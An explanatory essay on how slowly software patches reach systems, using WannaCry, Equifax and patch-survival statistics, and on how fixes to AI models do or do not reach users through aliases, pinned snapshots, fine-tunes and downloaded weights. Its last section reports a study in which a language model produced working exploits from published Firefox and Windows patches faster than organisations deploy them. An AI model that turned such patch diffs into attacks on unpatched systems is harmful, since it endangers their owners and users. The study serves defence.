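# Patch uptake gaps in software security and their analogue for AI models

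## How a fix travels from the developer to the user

A patch is a change to released software that removes a known flaw. It protects only the systems that run it, and many owners install patches late or never. A fix's uptake is the share of affected systems on which it is in effect at a given time. The uptake gap is the delay before a fix reaches affected systems, together with the share it never reaches. Developers of AI models also issue corrections for faults discovered after release. Whether those corrections reach users depends on how each user gets access to the model and who must act before the correction takes effect.

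Two measures describe the gap. An uptake curve plots the share of affected systems that have the fix against the days since its release, so the distance from the curve up to 100% is the share still without it. Residual exposure is the number of affected systems without the fix, added up over time. For example, ten machines that each go thirty days without the fix contribute 300 machine-days.

### The life of a patch

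CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of software flaws, adapts an international standard to divide the process into six phases. A researcher discovers a flaw and reports it to the vendor, or to a coordinator if necessary. An analyst checks the report and ranks it against others. The vendor then develops and tests a remedy, ideally a patch, and the public learns of the flaw and the remedy together. In the last phase, deployment, someone applies the remedy to the systems in use. Most of these belong to other people, and the vendor often has no control over them.

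In an organisation with many computers, deploying patches is a process in itself. *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes it as identifying, prioritising, acquiring and installing patches, then verifying the installation. With the vendor's part included, there are seven main steps. A researcher, a vendor employee or an attacker discovers the flaw. The vendor writes the fix, releases it and announces it. The organisation that runs the software tests the fix, installs it and verifies the installation.

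A patch protects a system only once it is installed. Until then, the system has the same flaw whether its owner has tested the patch or never heard of it. Souppaya and Scarfone explain that risk usually rises once a flaw becomes public, because attackers are then more likely to develop ways of exploiting it. An N-day vulnerability is a flaw that is publicly known, usually with a patch available, but still present on unpatched systems.

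Owners often have reasons to delay a patch. They may need to schedule an outage, test the patch, update other software that works with the patched program, or train staff. Meanwhile they can switch off the vulnerable feature, put the machine behind a firewall or isolate it from the network. These measures lower the risk, but according to Souppaya and Scarfone only a patch, update or upgrade can eliminate the flaw without removing functions.

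An organisation can also switch to software as a service, where the vendor runs the program on its own machines and customers use it over the internet. Souppaya and Scarfone class this as a transfer of risk, since the vendor takes over the patching. The vendor can protect every customer by installing a patch once. Many people use AI models this way, which is the best reason to expect that fixes to models will spread faster than patches to installed software.

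### Models, versions and names

The core of a modern AI model is its weights, a very large set of numbers that the developer sets by training the model on data. A programmer can often trace a software flaw to particular lines of code and rewrite them. Because weights have no such lines, a developer who wants to change a model's behaviour by changing its weights usually trains it further. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, typically on fewer examples and for a narrower purpose. A model made by further training or editing an existing one is a derivative, and the existing one is its base model.

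A hosted model stays on a provider's servers. Ordinary users reach it through a chatbot, and businesses build it into their own products through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights and run the model without the developer.

Each API request names the model that should answer it. A snapshot is one dated version of a hosted model, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. An alias is a general name, such as gpt-5, that the provider can redirect to a newer snapshot. Version pinning means requesting a fixed snapshot instead of an alias, so that the model does not change. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a survey of nine model providers and seven companies that host models, reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek kept the alias deepseek-chat while the model behind it changed across ten documented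 releases in nineteen months. An application that used the alias throughout ran on several different models with no change to its own code.

### Three kinds of fix

Suppose a model sometimes gives the wrong dose when a parent asks about a children's painkiller. The provider can deal with the fault in three ways.

The provider can make a system-layer fix, a correction around the model that leaves the weights alone. It might add a filter that catches answers about doses and replaces them with advice to ask a pharmacist, or change the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Either change can take effect for every request that passes through the provider's service. However, a system-layer fix is closer to a firewall than to a patch, because the fault remains in the weights and anyone who reaches the model by a path without the filter can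 still encounter it. For example, Abraham and Bucknall found that Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service applies a default content filter that OpenAI's own API lacks, so the same underlying model behaves differently depending on which company serves it.

A model-layer fix changes the model's weights. The provider trains the model on correct answers about doses and usually releases the result as a new snapshot. The old snapshot does not change and may stay available for a long time. The further training can also shift behaviour unrelated to doses, so a business with a working product has reason to test the new snapshot before switching, much as the owner of a server tests a patch.

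Finally, the provider can withdraw the faulty version, so that requests for it fail. Deprecation is the announcement that a model will be withdrawn on a stated date. On that date comes retirement, or shutdown, after which the hosted model no longer answers requests. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a running list of such announcements, gave notice on 11 June 2026 that gpt-5-2025-08-07 would shut down on 11 December 2026, and recommended the newer gpt-5.6-sol in its place. This was a routine retirement with no particular fault stated as the cause, but a withdrawal for safety would work in the same way. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and at least three for specialised variants, and warns that preview models may be retired with as little as two weeks' notice. It reserves the right to move faster where safety or compliance requires it.

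### Five routes to a model, and who must act on each

People use models through five main routes. The table shows who must act on each route before each kind of fix takes effect.

| Route | Filter or changed system prompt | Corrected weights | Withdrawal of the faulty version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alias | Provider | Provider, by redirecting the alias | Provider |
| Pinned snapshot | Provider | Application developer, by testing the new snapshot and changing the name in the code | Provider |
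| Hosted fine-tune | Provider | Customer, by repeating the fine-tuning on the corrected base model | Provider |
| Derivative of downloaded weights | Whoever runs the derivative | Maker of the derivative, by redoing it from the new weights; then whoever runs it, by installing the result | Whoever runs the derivative, by ceasing to use it |
| Unmodified downloaded copy | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy, by downloading the new weights | Whoever runs the copy, by ceasing to use it |

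An alias comes closest to software as a service. The provider redirects the name, and every application that uses it gets the corrected model with its next request. Chatbot users are in a similar position because the provider chooses the model that answers them. This is convenient, but the model can change without the customer's knowledge. Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update as a change that materially affects what users experience and that the provider does not disclose. In their survey, none of the seven providers with both an API and a chatbot disclosed which dated snapshot the chatbot was running.

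If an application uses a pinned snapshot, a correction to the weights reaches its users only when the developer switches to a newer snapshot, and the developer needs to know that there is something to correct. Providers often give poor notice of this. Abraham and Bucknall found that eight of the nine providers published release notes, but only two flagged safety-relevant changes in them. The notes covered launches and prices much better than changes in the behaviour of existing models. An application developer can therefore see that a newer snapshot exists without learning that it fixes a fault in the one in use.

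Verification is even harder. The owner of a patched server can check which version of a program is installed, but a customer of a hosted model sees only the name that the API returns and must trust the provider about which system is running. None of the nine providers offered a public way to confirm that the system answering requests was the one in the published safety evaluation. These findings rest on public documents and ordinary API access, so they don't cover what providers track internally. Better verification is possible. The hosting company Replicate already identifies each deployed version by a content hash, a short code computed from the version's contents. An outsider who has the hash of the tested version can later check that the version in service is identical.

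A hosted fine-tune is a customer's own variant of a model, which the provider trains and serves. The provider can still filter it or shut it down. But the variant has its own weights, so correcting the base model's weights does not change it. The customer has to repeat the fine-tuning, which may stop being possible. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform in stages, and from 6 January 2027 even active customers will be unable to start new training there. Their existing fine-tunes will keep running until OpenAI deprecates the base models, but after that date a customer who wants a corrected base will have to give up the fine-tune or train elsewhere.

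On the two routes that begin with a download, the original developer can do little more than publish better weights and advise people to use them. Abraham and Bucknall left open-weight releases without a hosted API out of their survey because silent updates happen in hosted deployments. A developer cannot change a file on someone else's disk. The person who runs the copy has to learn of the fix, test it, install it and verify it, as with a conventional patch. Users of a derivative also depend on its maker to redo the work first.

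Some downloaded copies of a model serve many people. For example, the hosting companies Together AI and Groq both offer OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to their customers. If a host replaces its copy, all the customers who use that copy get the new one. But each host decides whether to replace its copy, and OpenAI cannot make it do so.

### The case for correcting faults later

Some developers base part of their release policy on learning from use and making corrections afterwards. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment, which means releasing successively more capable systems and learning from each. In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* called for "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration" on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The company wanted society to adapt gradually, while the stakes were still fairly low. OpenAI's *How we think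 about safety and alignment* goes further, arguing that if AI progresses continuously, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

OpenAI's chief executive gave a more recent version in April 2026. "We will not get everything right, but we will learn quickly and course-correct," Altman (2026) wrote in *Our principles*. He added that iterative deployment was not the company's only safety strategy and that it also had to make safe systems. In November 2026, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for more caution in advance in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, arguing for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal would require safeguards before each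 step up in capability, so OpenAI evidently intends to address some faults in advance.

None of these statements includes an estimate of how much effort correction takes. Yet a policy of learning from release depends on developers being able to easily correct the faults they find afterwards. If correction is slow or difficult, each fault causes harm for longer. Developers must both make the fix and get it to everyone who has the fault. Delivery takes almost no effort when the developer can redirect an alias to the fixed version, but with downloaded weights it may require thousands of separate decisions by people the developer cannot identify.

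OpenAI's experience with GPT-2, an early language model, does little to settle whether a developer can recall weights once people have downloaded them. Altman recalls that the company was nervous about releasing the GPT-2 weights, and he now regards the worry as misplaced. He credits the episode with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment. But if the weights did little harm, nobody had to recall them, so the release did not test whether a recall was possible. OpenAI elsewhere accepts that, before sharing the weights of more capable models, a developer should consider how a malicious party might modify them, including by fine-tuning. The developer has to make that judgement before release, while it still holds the only copy.

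Ordinary software provides a much longer record of what happens when a fix exists but other people must deliver it. In 2017, the WannaCry worm and the attackers who breached the credit bureau Equifax both exploited flaws that already had patches.

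## WannaCry and Equifax: two disasters for which a patch existed

On 12 May 2017 a program called WannaCry began spreading, and it affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. It was both ransomware, which locks a computer's files and demands payment to release them, and a worm, which copies itself from machine to machine without anyone opening a file. The next day, attackers began taking data from Equifax, an American company that collects people's credit histories. They went unnoticed for 76 days and obtained personal information on about 145 million people.

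Both patches were about two months old at the time of the attacks. Public auditors and legislators investigated both attacks at length, so we know fairly precisely at which step each patch failed to reach the machines that needed it.

### WannaCry and the National Health Service

In 2017 the National Health Service (NHS) in England included 236 trusts, which run hospitals and other services, and thousands of general practices (GPs). The Department of Health had overall responsibility for cyber-security but left these local organisations to manage it. NHS Digital, a national body, sent them warnings and advice.

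According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2018), the department and the Cabinet Office wrote to trusts in 2014 that they needed "robust plans" to move off Windows XP, an ageing version of Microsoft's operating system, by April 2015. In July 2016 two official reviews warned that cyber attacks could cut staff off from patient records, and recommended that every health organisation provide evidence that it was improving its security. The department had work under way, but did not publish its formal response until July 2017, two months after WannaCry.

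In March 2017, Microsoft released a patch for the flaw that WannaCry later exploited, which was in the part of Windows that organisations use to share files internally. NHS Digital emailed trusts an alert on 17 March asking them to apply the patch, and sent another on 28 April. Trusts had eight weeks from the first alert, and two from the second, to finish the work before WannaCry struck.

The first trusts reported problems late on the morning of Friday 12 May. NHS England, the national body that leads the service's response to emergencies, declared a major incident at 4 pm and took over coordination at 6.45 pm. The NHS had never rehearsed for a national cyber attack, and local organisations reported the attack to whichever body they thought responsible, including the police. Many had lost their email or switched it off as a precaution, so staff shared information over WhatsApp on their own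 phones. That evening a security researcher activated a kill-switch in WannaCry that stopped it from locking more devices.

By then the worm had infected 34 trusts, locking staff out of devices. Another 46 were not classed as infected but reported disruption, so the attack affected at least 80 of the 236 trusts. These figures come from the revised audit of April 2018. The October 2017 edition gave a total of 81, and NHS England later reclassified three trusts from infected to disrupted. WannaCry also infected 603 other NHS organisations, including 595 GP practices.

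NHS England identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the total at about 19,494, based on the normal ratio of follow-up to first appointments. At least 139 patients had an urgent referral for possible cancer cancelled, and five trusts diverted emergency patients to other hospitals. No NHS organisation paid the ransom, and none reported harm to a patient. But nobody counted the GP appointments lost or the ambulances diverted, and the NHS had not calculated the total cost when the auditors reported.

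This toll understates how many organisations were open to attack. In the following four months, NHS England and NHS Digital found another 92 organisations, including 21 trusts, whose systems were trying to contact the internet domain that WannaCry used. Some of this traffic may have come from security staff investigating the worm, and some from systems infected after the kill-switch had made it harmless. Of the 34 infected trusts, 29 were in the north, the Midlands and the east, which NHS England attributes to the worm reaching those regions earlier in the day. Unpatched trusts elsewhere may have avoided infection only because they had a few more hours before the worm could reach them.

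### Why the patch was missing

The infected organisations were running either a supported version of Windows without the patch or a version that Microsoft no longer supported. NHS Digital told the auditors that most infected devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported and which more than 90% of NHS devices used. The owners of the infected Windows 7 devices could have installed the March patch but had not.

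A minority of the problems involved Windows XP, which still ran on about 5% of the NHS's computers and medical equipment. Microsoft had stopped releasing patches for it, so its users had nothing to install on 12 May. Some copies were inside MRI scanners and other machines that the manufacturers maintained and the trusts could not update themselves. According to NHS England and NHS Digital, the manufacturers' support was often poor. Microsoft issued a patch for XP immediately after the attack, which suggests that these machines had gone unpatched more because of Microsoft's support policy than because of any technical difficulty.

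The auditors found no clear relationship between infection and the leadership ratings that the health inspectorate had given trusts. The inspectorate had rated 12% of infected trusts inadequate, compared with 7% of organisations that escaped infection. This is a weak test of whether badly run trusts were more likely to be infected, because the inspections had not looked closely at cyber-security. Infection was more clearly related to size, with 23 of the 34 infected trusts employing more staff than the median trust. Some trusts told the auditors that mergers had left them with many different versions of Windows to integrate, and in some cases the worm spread automatically through a large network once it was inside.

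The larger failure was in central oversight. NHS Digital sent two alerts about this patch in six weeks, but neither it nor the department had any formal way to find out who had acted on them. NHS Digital also offered voluntary on-site security inspections. By 12 May it had inspected 88 trusts and none had passed, but it could not order any of them to fix the problems. Its own review later concluded that organisations with fairly mature security mostly followed its advice, while vulnerable ones took no action to improve. Trusts also tended to overestimate how ready they were.

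Once the attack began, NHS Digital and NHS England quickly set up a way to check who had installed the patch. That day, they required providers that had escaped infection to confirm by midnight that they had installed it. By the evening of Sunday 14 May, they could report that 3,486 GP practices, or 44%, had the necessary patches. The department had lacked such a measure of uptake for the previous eight weeks. The figure was low for the third day of a national emergency, although most practices close at weekends and NHS England had to work through their IT suppliers. The national bodies later wrote to every trust, asking its board to make sure that it had implemented all 39 alerts that NHS Digital had issued between March and May. Two of these were about WannaCry, and trusts had had to divide their attention between them and the other 37.

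### Equifax and the component nobody had listed

Unlike the NHS, Equifax had a central security team that could tell the rest of the organisation to install a patch and set a deadline. The flaw at Equifax was in Apache Struts, a free framework for building web applications. Because Struts runs inside other programs, a company can depend on it in several places without seeing it on a list of the products it has bought.

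On 7 March 2017 the Apache project published a bulletin rating the flaw critical and recommending fixed versions of Struts, according to the chronology in BTW Media's *Equifax and the 76 day patch window*. The next day US-CERT, the American government's computer emergency team, warned Equifax. On 9 March the company's security team emailed more than 400 people, telling them to patch affected systems within 48 hours. BTW Media points out that nothing in this process confirmed that every responsible owner had received and accepted the task.

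*Data Protection* (2018), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, found that Equifax's recipient list for the message about the Struts patch was out of date and left out the people who would have had to install it. *How Equifax Neglected Cybersecurity and Suffered a Devastating Data Breach* (2019), a report by the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that the developer who knew the company used Struts was not on the list. The developer's manager was on it but did not forward the message.

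As well as relying on the email, Equifax scanned its systems for vulnerable copies of Struts. Such a scan can find a component that everyone has forgotten, but the first one found nothing. IT World Canada's *Congress report*, an account of the House of Representatives' investigation, explains that staff ran it on the server's root directory, the top-level folder, when Struts was listed in a subdirectory. On 14 March the company installed a rule on its intrusion detection equipment to recognise attempts to exploit the flaw. On 15 March it used a different tool to scan 958 internet-facing systems twice, and again found nothing.

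The vulnerable server ran the online portal where consumers disputed errors in their credit records. Graeme Payne, a senior vice-president, had ultimate responsibility for the environment it belonged to. He testified that he "wasn't even aware that we were running Apache Struts" there, as quoted in ITAM Review's *Equifax and cybersecurity*. Equifax dismissed him for failing to forward an email about the flaw.

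Equifax staff had already identified Struts on this system in January 2017 while fixing an earlier flaw, according to ITAM Review. In July their colleagues were "surprised to discover" it there. If the January finding had gone into an inventory that the security team consulted, the team could have written to the portal's owners by name on 9 March and would have had reason to doubt a scan that found nothing.

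The later forensic review dated the first signs of exploitation at Equifax to 10 March, three days after the patch came out. According to GAO, these intruders confirmed that they could run commands on the portal but took no data. The theft began on 13 May and continued until the end of July. GAO put the number of people affected at at least 145.5 million, and the House investigators later gave 148 million. Equifax disclosed the breach publicly about six weeks after discovering it, and the Senate investigators criticised the delay.

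Equifax's own auditors had given it a detailed warning two years earlier. According to the Senate investigators, a 2015 internal audit found more than 8,500 known vulnerabilities that the company had not patched, over 1,000 of them on systems that outsiders could reach. The auditors also found that Equifax had no complete inventory of its computer systems and that it used an "honor system" for patching, in which the security team sent out instructions and trusted the recipients to follow them. Equifax did no follow-up audit to check whether it had fixed these problems.

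Equifax disputed the conclusion. Its executives told the Senate investigators that they had done everything possible to prevent the breach. Finextra's *US Senate castigates Equifax over data breach* reports that Mark Begor, who became chief executive after the breach, argued at a hearing that suffering one "does not mean that the Company failed to take cybersecurity seriously". A careful company can still lose to a skilled attacker, but the argument is less persuasive for Equifax. The Senate investigators noted that its two main competitors, TransUnion and Experian, had dealt with the same risks and avoided a breach. The 2015 audit had also described the missing inventory and unchecked instructions that later led Equifax to miss the Struts patch.

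### Where each fix stopped

The NHS's national bodies knew what most trusts needed to do. Nearly every trust used Windows 7, and the March alert applied to all of them, but the national bodies still had to find out which trusts had complied. If replies to the alert had been compulsory, the department would have had a list of trusts to chase and several weeks to chase them before the attack.

A compulsory reply would have helped Equifax less, because a manager who did not know that the portal used Struts could have truthfully reported having nothing to patch. To give a reliable answer, Equifax first needed a record of where Struts ran. Equifax also had no equivalent of the NHS's national emergency, which prompted everyone to look at once, because the attackers at Equifax had every reason to stay quiet.

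The two cases also show that uptake is a limited measure of danger. WannaCry spread indiscriminately, so the damage depended heavily on how many machines lacked the patch. Equifax was breached through one overlooked portal, and the company could have patched every other copy of Struts, reached nearly 100% uptake, and still lost the same records. Residual exposure has the same weakness, because it counts a day without the patch on a receptionist's computer the same as a day without it on a server with a path to millions of credit files.

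A developer that corrects an open-weight model is in much the same position as NHS Digital in March 2017, since it can only advise users to adopt the fix. A business that has built several products on pinned snapshots, perhaps through outside contractors, may resemble Equifax, because it can learn that a snapshot has a fault and still not know which of its products use that snapshot.

### Would patching alone have prevented the harm?

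The failure to install available patches leaves a good deal of the harm from WannaCry and Equifax unexplained. Patching would have protected the NHS's Windows 7 machines from WannaCry, and it probably would have protected the Equifax portal if the company had moved quickly. The House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018) summarises findings by the committee's Republican staff, who called the Equifax breach "entirely preventable". People often say the same of WannaCry because a patch existed.

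The XP machines are the clearest exception, because no patch for them existed until after the attack. Their owners could have protected them only by replacing them or isolating them from the network. Isolating a scanner might mean that staff had to carry its results by hand. The National Audit Office notes that trusts could not always remove XP, because some of their applications depended on it.

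A trust's own patching could not fully protect it either. Many of the 46 trusts that reported disruption had shut down their own email and other systems because no central advice had reached them in time. Others lost access to patient records or test results because they shared systems with an infected trust. (Some of the 46 had a few infected devices, which they had not reported as infections.) A fully patched hospital could still have spent the day working with pen and paper because machines at other trusts were infected. Most of this disruption would have been avoided if every trust had patched, but no single trust could bring that about.

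The auditors found that trusts could also have guarded against infection by managing their internet-facing firewalls, whether or not they had patched. Like the temporary measures that Souppaya and Scarfone describe, this would have left the flaw in place, and a firewall at the edge of a network does little to stop a worm already inside. But it would have given trusts more time to patch their Windows 7 machines and some protection for their XP ones.

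However, firewalls depended on the same local staff as patches did. The national bodies were not checking them, and asked every trust to secure its firewalls only after the attack. A second line of defence adds most when it fails for different reasons from the first, but a trust that had ignored two alerts about a critical patch might well neglect its firewalls too.

The first intruders got into Equifax's portal on 10 March, a day before the 48-hour patching deadline expired, so a team that patched right at the deadline would not have stopped them. Patching closes the flaw but does not remove an intruder who has already left another way back in. GAO treats the theft that began on 13 May as a separate incident, and the attackers used the same flaw, so a patch at any point in the two months before then would probably have prevented it. Equifax would still have needed to check the server for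 signs of the earlier intrusion.

The theft lasted so long for a different reason. Equifax had equipment that inspected traffic to and from the portal, but it could read encrypted traffic only with a valid digital certificate, a file that proves a system's identity and expires on a set date. The certificate had expired, so the attackers' encrypted commands and the stolen data passed through uninspected. The detection rule of 14 March may have been useless for the same reason, since equipment cannot match a pattern in traffic it cannot read. On 29 July staff installed a new certificate and noticed suspicious traffic almost at once.

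The inquiries differ on how long the certificate had been out of date. Equifax told GAO that it had expired about ten months before the breach, while the House investigators put the lapse at nineteen months. Either way, it had expired well before anyone discovered the Struts flaw. The House Oversight Committee reports that Equifax had let more than 300 certificates expire, including 79 used to monitor business-critical domains.

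Weak segmentation then made the theft much larger. Segmentation means dividing a network so that someone who breaks into one part cannot move freely to the others. The portal needed only three databases, but from it the attackers reached a store of unencrypted usernames and passwords. GAO found that these opened 48 more databases unrelated to consumer disputes. Over the following weeks, the attackers ran about 9,000 queries. With proper barriers between Equifax's systems, the breach would still have happened, but the attackers could have reached far fewer records.

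These other defences would have reduced the damage at Equifax and would also have worked against flaws that had no patch yet. The patch was no less important, because only it would have kept the attackers from using this flaw at all. In practice, the other defences were not separate from patching, because renewing a certificate is also routine maintenance that somebody has to remember, and a company without a reliable inventory is likely to miss both.

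Investigators studied these two organisations because the outcomes were so bad. Many others presumably left the same flaws unpatched in the spring of 2017 and came to no harm, so neither case shows how long a patch ordinarily takes to reach the systems that need it. Estimating that requires measuring large numbers of machines, including the ones that nobody attacked.

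## How fast patches spread, and why some systems never get them

Researchers who track a patch across many machines usually count the machines that still lack it. They use survival analysis, a method borrowed from medicine, where it estimates the share of patients still alive at each point after a diagnosis. In patching research, it estimates the share of machines that still have the flaw. The resulting survival curve is the uptake curve turned upside down, starting at 100% on the day of release and falling as owners install the patch.

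### A formula for the survival curve

A simple version of the curve separates the systems that will eventually get the patch from those that never will:

S(t) = f + (1 − f)e^(−βt)

S(t) is the share of affected systems still without the patch t days after its release, and f is the share that never gets it. The remaining share, 1 − f, installs it eventually, at a daily rate β (beta). If β is 0.02, about 2% of those still waiting install the patch each day. The term e^(−βt), where e is a constant of about 2.718, is the share of these eventual patchers still waiting on day t. It starts at 1 and shrinks towards zero, so S(t) falls towards f.

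The half-life is the time in which half of the waiting systems install the patch. It equals 0.693 divided by β and is often easier to picture than a daily rate.

As an invented example, suppose that 10% of systems never get a patch and that the rest are patched with a half-life of 45 days, which makes β about 0.0154. WannaCry struck 59 days after Microsoft released its patch. By day 59, about 40% of the systems that eventually get the patch would still lack it, or 36% of all systems. Adding the 10% that never get it leaves about 46% of systems exposed.

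Doubling the speed of patching would reduce exposure on day 59 more than getting every owner to patch eventually. If owners patched twice as fast, 25% of systems would be exposed that day, compared with 40% if they kept the 45-day half-life but all patched eventually. After a year, hardly any eventual patchers are still waiting, so about 10% of systems remain exposed at either speed, and only a lower f would help. A provider that redirects an alias to a corrected model gets close to the ideal case, with a very large β and an f of zero for the applications that use the alias.

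In *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, Lohn and Jackson (2022) used the same curve without f to compare how new technology might help attackers and defenders. Based on earlier measurements, they set β at 1/144, a half-life of about 100 days. They concluded that advances in deploying patches could matter more than automating the writing of either patches or exploits (programs or methods that take advantage of a flaw). Without f, their curve falls to 8% after a year and below 1% after two. They acknowledge that some systems may never be able to take a patch, and measured curves suggest there are too many of these to ignore.

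### What researchers have measured

Nappa, Johnson and colleagues, in *The Attack of the Clones* (2015), studied 1,593 vulnerabilities in ten Windows programs, including Chrome, Firefox, Adobe Reader and Microsoft Word. They used records from the security company Symantec, covering 8.4 million computers whose owners had agreed to share data about the program files they downloaded. The researchers used the file versions to tell when a computer moved from a vulnerable copy of a program to a patched one. They applied a standard statistical correction for computers that dropped out of the data before patching.

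They found that vendors caused little of the delay. For 77% of the vulnerabilities, patched copies began to appear within a week of public disclosure. But the typical patch then took 45 days to reach half of the vulnerable computers, and little more than a quarter of patches reached 95% of them before the study ended.

Patching speed varied widely between programs. Half of the vulnerable computers had a patched copy of Chrome within 15 days, compared with 79 days for Word and 247 for Adobe's Flash Player. Users had to update Wireshark, a network analysis tool, by hand, and none of its patches had reached half of the vulnerable computers by the end of 2012. Patches also spread faster on the few hundred computers with software typical of security analysts, reaching half of the vulnerable ones in 18 days instead of 45.

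The sample covered only users of Symantec's products, more than half of them in the United States, and only vulnerabilities disclosed between 2008 and 2012. It is more useful for comparing programs and users than for estimating how fast people patch now.

Patches for components inside other programs take an extra step to reach users, because those programs must switch to the fixed version. Java programmers get many components from Maven, a public registry of ready-made packages. Struts, the framework at Equifax, is a Java component of this kind. Yang-Smith and Abdellatif (2025), in *Tracing Vulnerabilities in Maven*, traced 3,362 vulnerabilities there and examined how long packages that depended on a vulnerable one took to switch to a fixed version.

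In 63% of cases, the fix came out before the flaw was disclosed, and the dependent package adopted it only after disclosure. The median delay in these cases was 151 days. Where disclosure came before the fix, the median was 249 days. In another third of cases, the dependent package adopted the fix before disclosure, perhaps because its maintainers routinely upgrade their components. The study covers only packages that depend directly on the flawed one. A company that uses a dependent package must wait for the package's maintainers to adopt the fix and then install their new release, and there may be several more packages in between.

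The best-known figures for organisations come from the annual *Data Breach Investigations Report*, in which the American telecommunications company Verizon combines data from many security firms and public bodies. The figures cover flaws in a catalogue maintained by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Attackers have already exploited every flaw in the catalogue, so organisations have good reason to treat them as urgent.

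According to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point*, the 2026 edition found that more than 13,000 organisations had fully remediated only 26% of these flaws, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to fully patch one rose from 32 days to 43. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* reports that Verizon blames this on the growing number of flaws. The median organisation had to patch 16 flaws from the catalogue in 2025, up from 11 in 2024.

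The 26% figure measures the share of flaws that organisations fully remediated. Qualys, a security company that contributed its records to Verizon's report, also measures the share of instances closed, where an instance is one flaw on one system. Its *The Broken Physics of Remediation* reports that organisations closed 91% of the instances of flaws in the same catalogue in 2025. An organisation that patches a flaw on 990 of its 1,000 computers has closed 99% of the instances but has not fully remediated the flaw. The share of instances closed measures how much of the work organisations have done, while the share of flaws fully remediated measures how often they leave nothing for an attacker to find. Equifax needed full remediation, because a single overlooked portal was enough for an attacker.

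### What each median measures

These medians cover different intervals, although people quote all of them as the "time to patch". Another common figure is the time developers take to write a fix. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues, 2023) reports a median of 34 days, based on changes in public code repositories that mentioned a known flaw by its official identifier. The table compares the five figures.

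| Source | Median | Start | End | Cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Przymus and colleagues | 34 days | First public mention of the flaw | The project's last code change that mentions it | Fixes more than a year after disclosure |
| Nappa and colleagues | 45 days | First patched copies appear | Half of the vulnerable computers have a patched copy | Patches that never reached half |
| Yang-Smith and Abdellatif | 151 days | Fixed version of a package comes out | Last release of a dependent package that still uses the vulnerable version | Dependent packages that never switched |
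| Verizon, as reported by CyberScoop | 43 days | Organisation detects the flaw | Organisation has fully patched it | Flaws never fully patched (presumably) |
| Qualys | 9 days | Organisation detects the flaw on a system | Organisation closes that one instance | Instances still open |

The 9-day and 43-day figures can both be right, because an organisation may patch most of its computers in the first week and take another month to deal with the last few. Verizon's median presumably covers only the flaws that organisations finished patching, since that was just 26% of them.

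Every row leaves out at least some unfinished cases, so these medians measure how quickly people patch when they do and are almost no help in estimating f. A median can also stay the same while the problem gets worse. Qualys found a median of 9 days in both 2024 and 2025, yet the share of instances still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw rose from 27% to 35%.

In *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, a summary written for Qualys, Abbasi argues that defenders worked as fast as before but had far more to do, since the number of instances grew by 78% in a year. The growth in workload makes this plausible. The steady median is weaker evidence because it excludes instances that were still unresolved. Qualys recommends automated patching and sells products that do it.

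Its survival curve is still the closest thing here to a measured S(t) for organisations. In 2025, 68% of instances were still open a week after CISA listed the flaw. The share fell to 35% after 28 days, 21% after 91 days and 9% (about 47 million instances) after 364 days. It changed by only 0.7 percentage points in the last twelve weeks, so 9% is a reasonable estimate of f for these flaws. The true share may be a little higher, because Qualys could not track for a full year the flaws that CISA added late in the period.

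The simple formula fits the two ends of this curve better than the middle. With f at 9% and β chosen to match the figure for day 28, it predicts that about 11% of instances would still be open on day 91, roughly half of what Qualys measured. This is probably because the formula uses one β for everyone, whereas some owners patch within days and others take months. The formula is useful for separating slow patching from no patching, but forecasts made with it will underestimate how long the slow owners take.

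### Why a published patch can raise the danger

An attacker can compare a program before and after a patch to work out what the vendor changed, and so where the flaw was. The patch therefore protects systems that install it but makes the flaw easier to exploit on every system that hasn't. The vendor can't prevent this by keeping the patch secret, because the people who run those systems need it.

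Attackers used to take longer to develop exploits. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, cite a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant in which 16 of 25 N-day vulnerabilities took a month or more to exploit. Even at that pace, few owners patched in time. Nappa and colleagues found dated exploits for 54 of the vulnerabilities they studied and estimated the share of computers still vulnerable when each exploit was first recorded. The median was 86%, so typically at most 14% of computers were patched before an exploit existed. The true share is probably lower, since attackers may have had an exploit before anyone recorded it. Many of the vulnerable computers had other protection, such as antivirus software, so the 86% figure measures the opportunity for attacks, not how many succeeded.

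One vendor's patch can also put another vendor's users at risk. Nappa and colleagues identified 80 vulnerabilities, each in code shared by two programs. The patches for the two programs came out a median of 11 days apart, and in one case 118 days apart. Even a single company can have trouble coordinating its patches. Adobe patched one flaw in Flash Player six days before patching Reader, which contained the same code. An attacker could have spent those six days studying the Flash patch to learn how to attack Reader.

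Xiao and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether language models make exploitation faster. They gave several models 18 recent security patches for part of the Firefox browser and 21 for the core of Windows. Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most capable model, produced working exploits for eight of the flaws in each set. It completed its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour. Mozilla had published the fix for that flaw in Firefox's source code 18 days before releasing the version that contained it. The Windows exploits cost about $2,000 each.

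The researchers compared these times with Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages updates for organisations. Autopatch typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of an organisation's enrolled devices, and it forces a restart on day 11. According to Xiao and colleagues, the model would have finished all eight Windows exploits before any of those devices received the update.

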